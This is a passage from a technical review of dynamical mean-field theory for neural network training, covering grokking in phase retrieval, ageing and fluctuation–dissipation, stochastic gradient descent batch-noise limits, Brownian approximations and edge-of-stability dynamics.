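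Using discrete-time DMFT, Montanari and Wang prove that a two-layer network learns nothing about the hard directions in any fixed number of gradient steps. They also prove that if $\delta$ is above a threshold, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) develops negative eigenvalues whose eigenvectors partly align with the hard directions. The loss then curves downwards towards these directions, so a small alignment should grow exponentially. The argument that this curvature leads to learning after about $\log d$ steps is heuristic, but simulations support it.

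They tested it on noiseless phase retrieval with a single neuron and between 1,000 and 4,000 inputs, running 60 trials at each setting. The predicted threshold of about 6 examples per input dimension matched the point where training from a random start began to succeed. The best spectral algorithm needs only 0.5 examples per dimension. Montanari and Wang explain that gradient descent needs more because it in effect uses a spectral method with a poor transformation of the labels.

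In one run with 5,000 inputs and $\delta = 17.5$, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its starting value. The neuron aligned with the signal later, and the gap between the two losses closed. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Montanari and Urbani found the opposite order. Their target has an easy direction, which the network learns before it can fit noise. Here, the neuron fits chance patterns in the training examples while its alignment with the signal is still growing from almost nothing. Learning before overfitting is therefore not a general rule for two-layer networks. The delay grows as $\delta$ approaches the threshold, because the downward curvature gets weaker.

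The curvature can also change during training. *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models* (2026) reviews work reporting that, in phase retrieval, the curvature points towards the signal only during limited periods. If such a period ends before the alignment has had time to grow, training might recover the signal in a small system but not in a much larger one.

### Slow relaxation and lasting memory

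Training can also be slow when there is no hidden direction to find. Cugliandolo and Kurchan found in 1993 that the spherical $p$-spin model keeps slowing down at low temperature, a behaviour called ageing. The time it takes to decorrelate from its state at time $s$ is comparable to $s$ itself, so the correlation between its states at two times depends on both times, not only on the difference between them.

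The equilibrium law that links the correlation and response functions is called the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. For a time difference $r$, it is

$$R(r) = -\frac1T\,\frac{dC(r)}{dr},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A system that forgets slowly on its own must also recover slowly from a push. An ageing system obeys this law over short time differences but not over long ones.

Ageing makes it hard to say where training would end. For pure noise and constant output weights, Montanari and Urbani conjecture that the final training loss in DMFT remains correct for times up to any fixed power of $n$. They base this on what is known about related spin glasses. Rigorous results on the long-time behaviour of DMFT are rare, and *Learning single index model with gradient descent* cites work on noisy gradient dynamics in spherical spin glasses as the notable exception.

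Linear regression also has lasting memory when there are fewer examples than weights, since its response function then levels off at $1-\delta$. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, interpret this as broken ergodicity, meaning that training explores only part of the space of weights and the weights always depend on their starting values. They use it to explain double descent, in which test error rises as a model approaches the size where it can just fit all its training data, then falls as the model grows further. They study how test error depends on model size after long training, not the delayed improvement during training seen in grokking.

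Let $C_0$ be the mean squared error of the starting weights and $D$ the variance of the label noise. After long training, Li and Goldenfeld find a mean squared test error of

$$\frac{\delta D}{\delta-1}\quad(\delta>1),\qquad (1-\delta)\,C_0+\frac{D}{1-\delta}\quad(\delta<1).$$

For $C_0 = 1$ and $D = 0.25$, the error is 0.5 at $\delta = 2$, where there are twice as many examples as weights, and 2.75 at $\delta = 1.1$. Below $\delta = 1$, it falls from 2.6 at $\delta = 0.9$ to 1.0 at $\delta = 0.5$. Simulations with 1,000 examples agree with the formulas. Near $\delta = 1$, the time needed to reach these values grows like $1/(1-\delta)^2$, so a short run would not show the full peak.

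The link to good generalisation is weaker than the title suggests. Lasting memory keeps the model from fitting noise, but it also keeps it from learning the signal. In this example, the error is back up to 1.18 at $\delta = 0.1$ and approaches 1.25, the error before training, as $\delta$ goes to zero.

The argument about the fluctuation–dissipation theorem is also less secure than the formulas. Li and Goldenfeld derive that the theorem holds for $\delta > 1$ and fails for $\delta < 1$ by assuming that late-time correlations depend only on the time difference. Under gradient flow, the initial error along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ contributes $e^{-\lambda(t+s)}$ to the correlation between times $t$ and $s$. This term depends on the sum of the two times and decays, so for $\delta > 1$ no lasting fluctuations remain for the theorem to describe.

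## Stochastic gradient descent with small and large batches

Most of the calculations so far use the whole data set at every step, but practitioners nearly always train with SGD. SGD draws a random batch of examples at each step, so two runs differ even if they start from the same weights and use the same data. DMFT can include this randomness, but the form of the equations depends on the batch size. The limit is a discrete-time DMFT if the batch stays a fixed fraction of the data set as the data set grows. If that fraction shrinks to zero, the limit runs in continuous time but still differs from gradient flow.

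One parameter connects the two cases. Scale each input vector $x_i$ to have length close to 1, and let $B$ be the number of examples in a batch. An SGD step is then

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \tau\sum_{i\in\text{batch}} x_i\,\ell(r_i,z_i),\qquad \tau=\frac{\eta}{B}.$$

The ratio $\tau$ measures how strongly a step corrects each example it uses. For a linear model with squared loss, a step on one example multiplies the error on that example by $1-\tau$. (The earlier full-batch regression with $\delta=2$ and a step size of 0.5 corresponds to $\tau=0.25$.)

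### Batches that are a fixed fraction of the data

*Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) studies a single neuron that learns to classify clouds of random points. In the simpler task, two clouds with opposite labels lie on opposite sides of the origin. In the harder task, the two outer clouds share a label, and the neuron must separate them from a third cloud at the origin. No flat boundary can do this, so the neuron squares its output and compares it with a threshold. The resulting loss is not convex and can have many bad minima.

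To describe the batches, Mignacco and colleagues give every example a random selector $\chi$, which is 1 when the example is in the batch and 0 otherwise. At each step, each selector is 1 with probability $b$, independently of the others, so a batch contains about $bn$ examples. The typical prediction on a training example becomes

$$r_k = u_k - \tau\sum_{j<k} R_\theta(k,j)\,\chi_j\,\ell(r_j,z).$$

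This equation matches the full-batch one except that its memory term includes only the steps that used the example. The averages that determine the other noise and response functions now also run over the selectors.

In the regression example, suppose we keep $\delta=2$ and the same average step but use a random half of the data, so that $\tau$ doubles to 0.5. The noise in the first step then has twice its full-batch variance, and the test loss falls from 1 to 0.5 instead of 0.375. After the step, the average squared error is 0.25 for training examples in the batch and 0.5 for those outside it, the same as for new examples.

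Ordinary SGD is difficult to describe with the continuous-time equation that physicists usually want. As the step size shrinks, the selectors switch on and off ever faster and do not approach any continuous-time process. Their effect on the weights averages out, which would leave plain gradient flow. Mignacco and colleagues therefore introduced persistent SGD, in which an example that enters the batch stays there for a random time that does not shrink with the step size. In one of their settings, the batch contains 30% of the data, and an example spends on average 0.71 units of time inside the batch and 1.67 outside, or about 3.6 and 8.3 steps at a step size of 0.2. With shorter stays, persistent SGD approaches ordinary SGD.

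The calculated test errors matched simulations of persistent SGD with only 500 inputs. They matched ordinary SGD equally well when Mignacco and colleagues set the time step of the equations equal to the learning rate. In the three-cloud task, the two outer clouds are symmetric, so the infinite system never improves on random guessing in any fixed time, as in phase retrieval. The researchers therefore started the equations with the small alignment of a finite network. A discrepancy remained at intermediate times, but it shrank as the number of inputs grew from 500 to 10,000.

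Mignacco and colleagues also conclude that small batches act as a regulariser, because they lowered the test error late in training and kept the weights small. This conclusion is less well supported than their equations. Their update rule does not divide the batch gradient by $b$, so a small batch reduces the average gradient of the loss but not the penalty on large weights. At $b=0.2$, the penalty is on average five times as strong relative to the loss as in full-batch training. Without a penalty, small batches simply slow training down. Both effects could produce some of the same results without batch noise.

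Later work, which Urbani reviews, does divide by $b$ and examines the noise. If no flat boundary can separate two clouds, the training loss stays above zero and SGD settles into a steady state in which it keeps fluctuating. An effective temperature, calculated from the correlation and response functions, describes the strength of these fluctuations. It depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the persistence time. If such a boundary exists, SGD finds it and stops, because the gradient of every example is then zero. Another measure of the noise is how far apart two runs drift when they start from the same weights but draw different batches. This distance does not change steadily with batch size, and the reason is unknown.

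### A proof for discrete steps

Two years after the physics calculation, Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues (2022), in *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods*, proved that the discrete-time equations are exact for batches that are a fixed fraction of the data. The theorem applies to any fixed number of steps, and the steps need not be small. It covers any fixed number of neurons, learning-rate schedules and added thermal noise. It also covers momentum, both the basic form (Polyak's heavy-ball method) and Nesterov's version, which computes the gradient at a point further ahead.

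The proof relies on Gaussian inputs. After the first step, the algorithm has used the data matrix $X$ only through its product with the starting weights and through the gradient. These products fix how $X$ acts along a few directions, but because $X$ is Gaussian, it remains as random as before in all perpendicular directions. Gerbelot and colleagues therefore split every later step into two parts. The part along directions already used becomes the drift and the memory, and the perpendicular part becomes new Gaussian noise. If the number of steps is fixed, the used directions stay few compared with $d$.

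If each step uses a fresh data matrix, none of its directions have been used before, so the memory disappears. In that case, the theory matched a single simulation with just 50 examples and 100 inputs.

Celentano and colleagues' theorem for full-batch training requires independent inputs, which need not be Gaussian. Gerbelot and colleagues allow correlated Gaussian inputs, provided that no direction has zero variance and the largest variance stays bounded. When the inputs are correlated and the weights are penalized, the equation for the weights no longer separates into one equation per weight, although the noise and memory still depend on a few averages. The loss must be twice differentiable, but its derivative may grow like a polynomial, so the result covers a model that squares its output, which the earlier theorem excludes. Gerbelot and colleagues do not take the step size to zero.

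### Small batches and random jumps

A batch of 32 examples from a data set of a million is poorly described as a fixed fraction of the data. Classical SGD theory handles such batches by keeping the number of weights fixed and shrinking the learning rate. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that SGD then approaches the solution of an ordinary differential equation. The random deviations from this solution have size about $\sqrt{\eta/B} = \sqrt\tau$, so they vanish along with the learning rate.

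The noise can persist in high dimensions. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models*, let the batch size grow like $n^\alpha$, with $0 \le \alpha < 1$, and scale the learning rate in the same way so that $\tau$ stays fixed. The case $\alpha=0$ includes batches of a single example. The number of steps in an epoch, which uses each example once on average, therefore grows with $n$. Each step changes a typical weight only slightly, so the weights follow a continuous path when time is measured in epochs.

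The predictions on the training examples do not. SGD chooses each batch at random, so the number of times it uses a given example in one epoch approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1. About 37% of the examples never appear in that epoch, another 37% appear once, 18% twice and 8% more often. These numbers do not become more even as the data set grows, and each use changes the prediction by a finite amount. Let $J(t)$ count how often SGD has used a typical example up to time $t$. Its prediction obeys

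$$r(t) = u(t) - \tau\int_0^t R_\theta(t,s)\,\ell\big(r(s^-),z\big)\,dJ(s),$$

where $s^-$ means the moment just before the jump. With squared loss, each jump multiplies the error by $1-\tau$, and the response function then determines how much of this correction remains.

All values of $\alpha$ below 1 lead to the same equations. A batch of one and a batch of 20 should therefore give the same training curves if both have the same $\tau$ and the data set is large enough. Earlier experiments had suggested that the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters more than the batch size itself. Fan and Wang compared batches of one with batches of $n^{1/3}$ examples and found that the curves agreed closely.

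| Batch | Limit for large $n$ and $d$ | Randomness for one example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fraction, redrawn at each step | Discrete time | Selector that is 0 or 1 at each step |
| Fixed fraction, persistent, step size to zero | Continuous time | Selector that switches at random times |
| Vanishing fraction, fixed $\tau$ | Continuous time | Poisson jumps |
| Vanishing fraction, $\tau$ to zero | Gradient flow | None |

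Fan and Wang prove that the equations have a unique solution and that SGD converges to it over any fixed number of epochs. They first simplify SGD so that it updates its gradients only at the start of each short time interval. AMP gives the limit of this version as $n$ and $d$ grow, and they then shrink the intervals. The jumps make this last step harder than for gradient flow, because one can no longer define the response of the predictions by differentiating at a single instant. Fan and Wang instead define it through the total effect of a disturbance spread over time.

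The theorem applies when the number of neurons is fixed and the inputs have independent entries, which need not be Gaussian. The functions that determine the updates must have bounded first and second derivatives. Squared loss for a linear model meets this condition, as does a smooth penalty applied to each weight separately.

The jumps also make the equations easier to solve numerically. Over four epochs, a simulated example undergoes only about four jumps, whereas gradient flow requires an update at every small time step. The SGD theory is more realistic than the gradient flow theory, and Fan and Wang report that it was also substantially faster to simulate.

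### Replacing the jumps with Brownian motion

At about the same time, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) independently derived a DMFT for a common approximation to SGD in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*. The approximation replaces batch sampling with Brownian motion, a continuous random path with independent Gaussian increments, and matches the mean and covariance of each SGD step to leading order. In the equation for a typical prediction, $dJ(s)$ becomes $ds+dW(s)$, where $W$ is Brownian motion and time is again in epochs. Nishiyama and Imaizumi call the process stochastic gradient flow, a name Mignacco and colleagues had already used for a different process, the continuous-time limit of persistent SGD.

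For a single example, the Brownian approximation preserves the average squared error but not the full distribution of the error. Suppose the error starts at $\Delta=1$ and $\tau=0.8$. In the jump version, SGD uses the example at random times, once per epoch on average, and each use multiplies the error by 0.2. In the Brownian version, the error follows $d\Delta=-0.8\,\Delta\,(dt+dW)$. The average squared error falls like $e^{-0.96t}$ in both versions. The average fourth power, however, falls like $e^{-0.998t}$ with jumps and grows like $e^{0.64t}$ with Brownian motion, because the Brownian path occasionally produces very large errors. After one epoch, the error is still exactly 1 in 37% of runs of the jump version, which practically never happens in the Brownian version.

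In linear regression, the training and test losses are averages of squares and the equations are linear in the predictions, so the losses depend only on the mean and covariance of the noise, which are the same for SGD and the Brownian process. Fan and Wang prove that these losses agree in the limit even when $\tau$ is not small. In simulations with 8,000 examples, 10,000 inputs and $\tau=0.8$, the training loss, the average squared weight and the alignment with the true weights matched closely. The share of training predictions between −1 and 1 differed by the amount DMFT predicts.

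For this linear case, Nishiyama and Imaizumi reduce the theory to an equation for the training loss $L(t)$, here the mean squared error:

$$L(t)=L_0(t)+\tau\int_0^t H(t-s)\,L(s)\,ds.$$

Here time is measured as in gradient flow, $L_0$ is the loss under gradient flow, and $H(t)$ is the average of $\lambda^2e^{-2\lambda t}$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the data covariance matrix. The batch noise at time $s$ is proportional to the loss at that time, and $H$ describes how the noise's effect on the loss decays as training continues. A similar formula gives the test loss. Paquette and colleagues had earlier found equivalent equations using random matrix theory.

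The total area under $H$ is half the average eigenvalue, or 1/2, so after long training the equation gives a training loss that approaches $L_0(\infty)/(1-\tau/2)$, provided that $\tau$ is below 2. If there are more examples than weights, the batch noise adds $\tau/2$ times this limiting training loss to the final test loss. For example, with twice as many examples as weights and label noise of variance 0.25, gradient flow ends with a training loss of 0.125 and a test loss of 0.5. SGD ends at 0.25 and 0.625 with $\tau=1$, and at about 0.167 and 0.542 with $\tau=0.5$, so lowering the learning rate late in training removes much of the excess loss.

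When there are fewer examples than weights, gradient flow fits the data perfectly and $L_0(\infty)$ is zero. The batch noise then vanishes along with the training loss, as it does for two separable clouds. Without a penalty, SGD reaches the same weights as gradient flow from the same start, because every update is a combination of the training inputs and such updates can reach only one perfect fit. In linear regression, batch noise therefore cannot lead training to a better solution among those that fit the data.

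### Where the approximation fails

In a nonlinear model, the gradient after a jump depends nonlinearly on the size of the jump. The mean and covariance of the noise are then no longer enough to determine the limit, and the Brownian process has a different limit from SGD. Nishiyama and Imaizumi acknowledge this mismatch and expect the approximation to be good when $\tau$ is small.

They tested it on logistic regression with 1,024 inputs and 2,048 examples, using a batch size of 10 and several learning rates. For each setting, they averaged the share of misclassified training and test examples over ten runs of SGD and compared it with the numerical solution of their equations. The agreement was good at all the values of $\tau$ they tried, even though the labels jump from −1 to 1, which violates the theorem's smoothness conditions. The test supports the approximation for a convex loss, where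 all methods approach the same minimum.

Fan and Wang looked for differences between SGD and the Brownian process with non-convex losses. They trained a single neuron with 10,000 inputs on 8,000 examples, in batches of one example and with a large $\tau$ of 3. They used the Huber loss, which limits the gradient from any one example because it is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. After four epochs of SGD or the Brownian process, they switched to gradient flow until training converged.

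With a hyperbolic-tangent activation, the results of the two methods grew apart during the four epochs but came together again under gradient flow. Fan and Wang suggest that both methods had come close to similar minima and were only fluctuating around them differently. With a sine activation, the difference remained, and SGD ended with smaller weights and better alignment with the true weights than the Brownian process did. DMFT predicted the gap in both cases, so the gap is typical of the two methods in a large system, where nearly all SGD runs end with the same statistics and these differ from the statistics shared by nearly all Brownian runs.

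The sine experiment is the clearest sign that the shape of the batch noise, not just its strength, can affect what a model learns, but it is only one example, with an unusual activation and a very large learning rate. In the hyperbolic-tangent task, the Brownian approximation was accurate at $\tau=0.5$, less accurate at $\tau=1.25$, and worse still at $\tau=2.5$.

### Small learning rates and abundant data

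SGD approaches gradient flow as $\tau$ becomes small. Training then needs about $1/\tau$ times as many epochs to make the same progress, so SGD uses each example many times. At $\tau=0.01$, 100 epochs use a typical example about 100 times, give or take 10, a relative fluctuation of 10% that shrinks like $\sqrt\tau$. The jumps therefore average out to a steady drift, and Fan and Wang recover the equations that Celentano and colleagues proved for gradient flow. Whether a learning rate is small thus depends on the batch size, and a rate that is small for a batch of 100 can be large for a batch of one.

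With abundant data, SGD approaches a different limit, called one-pass or online learning, in which every step uses a new example. Suppose $\delta = 20$, so there are 20 times as many examples as inputs, and SGD takes $2d$ steps with one example each. It uses each example 0.1 times on average, and only about 5% of its steps revisit an example. As $\delta$ grows further, revisits disappear, and so does the memory. Fan and Wang checked this with 4,000 inputs by raising $\delta$ from 0.5 to 20, and the alignment curves approached those of one-pass SGD.

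One-pass learning is much simpler to describe. If the only penalty is on the squared size of the weights, two numbers suffice for a single neuron: the average squared weight and the alignment with the true weights. In linear regression they combine into the average squared error $E$ of the weights. If time $t$ is the number of steps divided by $d$ and the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -2\tau E + \tau^2\,(E+\sigma^2).$$

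The first term is progress along the average gradient, and the second is the noise from using one example at a time. Without label noise, the error falls fastest at $\tau=1$. Gradient flow on the average loss over all possible data has only the first term, so one-pass SGD follows it only when $\tau$ is small. For other penalties, two numbers are not enough, and Fan and Wang derive an equation for the whole distribution of weights.

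Revisiting examples can also let SGD learn a task that one-pass SGD cannot begin to learn. Suppose the label $y$ depends on the input only through a single combination $z$, and the average of $zy$ is zero. If one-pass SGD starts from random weights, its weights stay unaligned with the true weights for any number of steps proportional to $d$. When SGD reuses examples, the first visit to an example shifts the prediction by an amount that depends on $y$. The gradient at the second visit therefore contains higher powers of $y$, which may carry information that $y$ does not.

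The function $y=z^3-3z$ illustrates this. For a standard Gaussian $z$, the average of $zy$ is zero, but the average of $zy^3$ is 324. (The theorem needs a target that grows more slowly.) Fan and Wang calculate that, for suitable activations, the alignment at first grows in proportion to $t^2$, because a sample must be visited twice to produce any. The alignment is therefore nonzero after any fraction of an epoch, however small. For phase retrieval, with $y=z^2$, every power of $y$ is an even function of $z$, so its average product with $z$ is zero. Revisiting samples therefore does not help in this way, and training still needs about $\log d$ epochs to escape.

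### Open questions

The theorems for small batches hold for a fixed number of epochs, and very little is known about what happens later. Fan and Wang ask whether SGD usually reaches zero training loss when a model has far more weights than examples, and what test loss it can achieve after many epochs. We also don't know in general when SGD and gradient flow end in minima with different test losses. Montanari and Urbani calculated when overfitting begins in full-batch training of wide two-layer networks. A similar calculation for small batches would have to follow the jumps over the same long times.

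Whether the equations for the Brownian process have a solution at all times is not fully settled. Nishiyama and Imaizumi prove that a unique solution exists for all times if the gradient is linear in the prediction, as in linear regression, or if there is no batch noise. Otherwise, their proof guarantees this only up to a time that, by their rough estimate, falls to a quarter when $\tau$ doubles. They attribute this limit to their proof, because the original high-dimensional process does not diverge in finite time. Fan and Wang's theorem also covers the Brownian process and has no time limit, which largely settles the question for losses that satisfy the theorem's conditions. It does not cover the more general updates that Nishiyama and Imaizumi allow, whose form can change during training.

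The analysis also assumes that SGD draws each batch independently at random, which gives rise to the Poisson distribution. Most software instead shuffles the data and uses each example exactly once per epoch. Fan and Wang expect their method to extend to fixed orders of this kind, with more complicated equations.

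## Step sizes at the edge of stability

A network trained on its full data set with large steps can spend most of the run at the limit of stability. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) documented this in a wide range of networks. Discrete-time DMFT allows steps of any fixed size, and it covers this regime in very wide networks with few training examples. In the proportional limit, however, it can miss a single unstable direction.

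### Sharpness in trained networks

Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 hyperbolic-tangent neurons on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose almost throughout training but stayed below the limit of 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening. With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the direction of largest curvature, a little further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, whereas training on a quadratic loss would have diverged.

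A further test showed that the step size was limiting the sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 during the hovering phase, the sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped at the new limit.

The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks, deep linear networks and a transformer trained on text. The most extreme case was a VGG network, a standard deep convolutional design, trained on all of CIFAR-10. In a numerical solution of gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 to remain stable along that whole path, and training would then take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, training took 329 steps. The stability limit at that step size is a sharpness of 12.5, and the sharpness under gradient flow reached about 180 times that limit.

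The rule has exceptions. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the sharpness typically drops at the end of training. With small batches, it doesn't settle at a value that one can calculate from the step size. The rule still holds with momentum, but the limit is different. For the heavy-ball method with momentum parameter $\beta$, it is $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, or $3.8/\eta$ for the common choice $\beta=0.9$.

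In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied training before a run reaches the stability limit. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers, at learning rates from $10^{-7}$ upwards, for 200,000 steps each. They compared optimisers by effective learning rate, which for heavy-ball momentum is $\eta/(1-\beta)$. At low rates, the runs followed almost the same curves whatever the optimiser, as gradient flow predicts. At middle rates, the sharpness grew, and each run left the common curve as it approached its own stability limit. At high rates, the final sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate.

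The low-rate results partly reflect how little training those runs did. At an effective rate of $10^{-7}$, 200,000 steps cover only 0.02 units of gradient-flow time. But the overlap suggests that gradient flow, and any continuous-time theory built on it, can be accurate until a run reaches its limit. Cohen and colleagues found the same for many of their networks, but not for the transformer or the deep linear network.

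### How the oscillation limits itself

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training doesn't diverge. Let $u$ be the direction of largest curvature and $S$ the sharpness, and suppose the weights jump between two points at distance $x$ on either side of a centre. The steep parts of the two gradients point in opposite directions and cancel. The average of the gradients is approximately

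$$\nabla L + \frac{x^2}{2}\,\nabla S .$$

The second term appears because the gradient of the sharpness is the third derivative of the loss, taken twice along $u$. Gradient descent moves against this average, so the jumping pushes the centre towards lower sharpness, and the push grows with the square of the jump size.

Let $y$ be the sharpness minus its limit $2/\eta$. A simplified version of the dynamics is

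$$x_{k+1} = -(1+\eta y_k)\,x_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + \eta\Big(\alpha - \frac{\beta}{2}x_k^2\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of progressive sharpening and $\beta$ is now the squared length of $\nabla S$. While $x$ is small, the sharpness rises steadily. Once $y$ is positive, the jumps grow exponentially. When $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\beta$, the push outweighs the sharpening and $y$ starts to fall. The jumps keep growing until $y$ turns negative, after which they shrink and the cycle begins again. Damian and colleagues point out that the size of the jumps and the excess sharpness follow the equations of predators and prey in ecology, which also cycle without running away.

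Meanwhile, the weights make ordinary progress in all other directions. The overall path stays close to that of an algorithm that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. Damian and colleagues prove this under several assumptions, including that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one direction is unstable. Cohen and colleagues observed that the next few eigenvalues also climb to about $2/\eta$, so the second assumption often fails later in training.

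Gradient flow includes progressive sharpening, but it has no stability threshold to limit the sharpness and no effect that pushes the sharpness back down. Without the threshold, the weights never start to oscillate, so $x$ stays at zero and the extra term vanishes. Continuous-time DMFT for full-batch training describes gradient flow in a very large system, so it leaves out the same effects.

The continuous-time equations for small batches don't recover the oscillations seen at the edge of stability. In linear regression, these equations become unstable at $\tau=2$ because updates overcorrect the errors on single examples. The average step is still far too small to make the weights oscillate along a sharp direction of the whole loss.

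### A wide network with one training example

The number of training examples stays fixed in the infinite-width limit, so each independent pattern of errors across them accounts for a noticeable share of the total error, and the equations can track every pattern. For squared loss, stability depends mainly on the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, because this kernel has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the main part of the Hessian.

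Bordelon and Pehlevan wrote down the discrete-time equations for the simplest case, the linear network with one hidden layer and one training example that served earlier as a hand-solved example of feature learning. With prediction $f$, error $\Delta=1-f$ and tangent kernel $K$, which is here a single number, they are

$$f_{k+1} = f_k + \eta K_k\Delta_k + \eta^2\gamma_0^2 f_k\Delta_k^2,$$

$$K_{k+1} = K_k + 4\eta\gamma_0^2 f_k\Delta_k + \eta^2\gamma_0^2\Delta_k^2K_k .$$

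Without the $\eta^2$ terms, these are the gradient-flow equations in small steps. At $\gamma_0=3$, iterating the full equations from $f=0$ and $K=2$ with large steps leads to different endpoints from gradient flow.

| Step size | Stability limit $2/\eta$ | Final $K$ | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | None | 6.32 | 1 |
| 0.325 | 6.15 | 6.00 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 5.71 | Alternates between 4.57 and 7.14 | Alternates between 0.76 and 1.19 |
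| 0.4 | 5.00 | Alternates between 3.21 and 7.79 | Alternates between 0.53 and 1.30 |

This happens because each step multiplies $h+z$ by $1+\eta\gamma_0\Delta$ and $h-z$ by $1-\eta\gamma_0\Delta$, where $h$ is a neuron's forward signal and $z$ is its backward signal. Unless the steps are very large, the product of the two factors has absolute value below 1 whenever there is an error to correct. Large errors and overshoots therefore shrink one of the combinations, which lowers the value of $K$ at which the network fits its example. That value can't go below $2\gamma_0$, which is 6 here. At a step size of 0.325, the reduction is just enough to bring $K$ under the limit. At 0.35, no perfect fit is stable, and the network alternates forever between overshooting and undershooting.

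Bordelon and Pehlevan compared the equations with simulated networks of 500 neurons. For small $\gamma_0$, the kernel levelled off below the limit of $2/\eta$, and for large $\gamma_0$ it rose to the limit and then oscillated around it. The scatter between networks fell even after the kernel had reached the limit, so infinite-width DMFT doesn't break down merely because training is at the edge of stability.

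However, a network trained on a single example does not reproduce everything Cohen and colleagues saw. It has only one prediction to correct, so once that prediction oscillates, no other part of the loss can keep falling. Reproducing oscillation alongside a falling loss takes several examples, and the computation needed to solve the equations rises steeply with the number of examples.

### Large learning rates as width grows

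The amount of sharpening depends on how a network is scaled as its width increases. Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wider networks under both default and lazy scaling. Sharpening disappears in the lazy limit because the kernel stays fixed, but it can persist at any width in the feature-learning regime. *MLPs at the EOC* (Terjék, 2025) cites work by Noci and colleagues, who found that sharpness depends heavily on width under lazy scaling but hardly at all under feature-learning scaling.

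Lazy networks can still react to a step size that is too large from the start. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that the loss may first shoot up and then fall again after the weights have jumped to a flatter region, which they called a catapult. The equations for one example contain this effect. When the error has become very large, $f$ is close to $-\Delta$, and the change in the kernel per step is approximately

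$$\eta\gamma_0^2\Delta^2(\eta K-4).$$

The kernel therefore falls if $\eta K$ is below 4. In the lazy scaling, however, $\gamma_0^2$ is of order $1/N$, so $K$ hardly changes until the error is of order $\sqrt N$. If $\gamma_0^2=1/N$ and $\eta K$ starts at 2.2, the error grows by 20% per step, and in a network of 10,000 neurons it takes about 25 steps for the kernel to change noticeably. In an infinitely wide network, the error never becomes large enough to change the kernel in a fixed number of steps, so the infinite-width equations describe the error's growth but not its recovery.

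Terjék proposes a learning-rate schedule that exploits the catapult. It adjusts to the local shape of the loss and can keep a network in the catapult phase until training stops. He also proposes making the hidden layers of plain deep networks wider with depth, which limits how fast neurons' inputs change in later layers, even at infinite width. He presents his explanation of why features develop as a hypothesis, supported by experiments but not proved. It relates progressive sharpening, the edge of stability and the catapult to the angle between each new update and the sum of all earlier ones.

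Under the default scaling in common software, Yang and Hu's theory requires the learning rate to shrink like $1/N$ as the width $N$ grows, but in practice the best rate shrinks more slowly. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas et al., 2025) traces much of the discrepancy to the loss function. With cross-entropy, the network's raw outputs can grow without bound as width increases while the loss, the gradients and the hidden activity remain stable, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs is bounded. Some networks classified as unstable in the infinite-width limit therefore train well. With squared error, this derivative is unbounded, and the usual limit on the learning rate applies.

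### One unstable direction among a million

The proportional limit presents a different difficulty, because only one direction or a handful may be unstable at the edge of stability. In the earlier regression example with a step size of 1, the discrete-time equations captured the divergence because a fixed fraction of all directions were too steep.

Suppose a model has $d$ = 1,000,000 weights, and training is stable in every direction except one, where $\eta\lambda=2.2$. Each step multiplies the error along this direction by −1.2, and therefore the squared error by 1.44. If the direction starts with an equal share of the total squared error, one millionth, then after $k$ steps its contribution is

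$$\frac{1.44^{\,k}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

of the original total. This is still below 0.2% after 20 steps. It reaches the size of the whole original error after about 38 steps and then keeps growing.

DMFT does not capture this growth. For any number of steps fixed in advance, the contribution goes to zero as $d$ goes to infinity, so the equations show the error falling smoothly. Yet even with a trillion weights, the growth takes only about 76 steps, which is a very short training run. The failure comes from taking $d$ to infinity before the number of steps, as with the slow escape from a random start in phase retrieval. The discrete-time equations handle the step size exactly, so the step size is not the cause.

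The equations can follow an unstable direction that carries a fixed share of the error from the beginning, for example because it lines up with the true signal. The method of Lauditi and colleagues can also locate isolated singular values, but finding a steep direction doesn't bring its effect on training back into the equations. Self-stabilisation starts only when the jumps are large enough to change the sharpness, and jumps that grow from a $1/d$ share of the error reach that size after the period the theory covers.

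### Averaging over the jumps

Several researchers have instead looked for equations that hold at the edge of stability in a given finite network. These equations take the loss and its curvature from the network, so they can follow a single run, including one with only one unstable direction, but using them requires simulating the network. DMFT, by contrast, calculates typical behaviour from the architecture and the statistics of the data. For instance, it can predict without training a network how the test loss depends on the number of examples.

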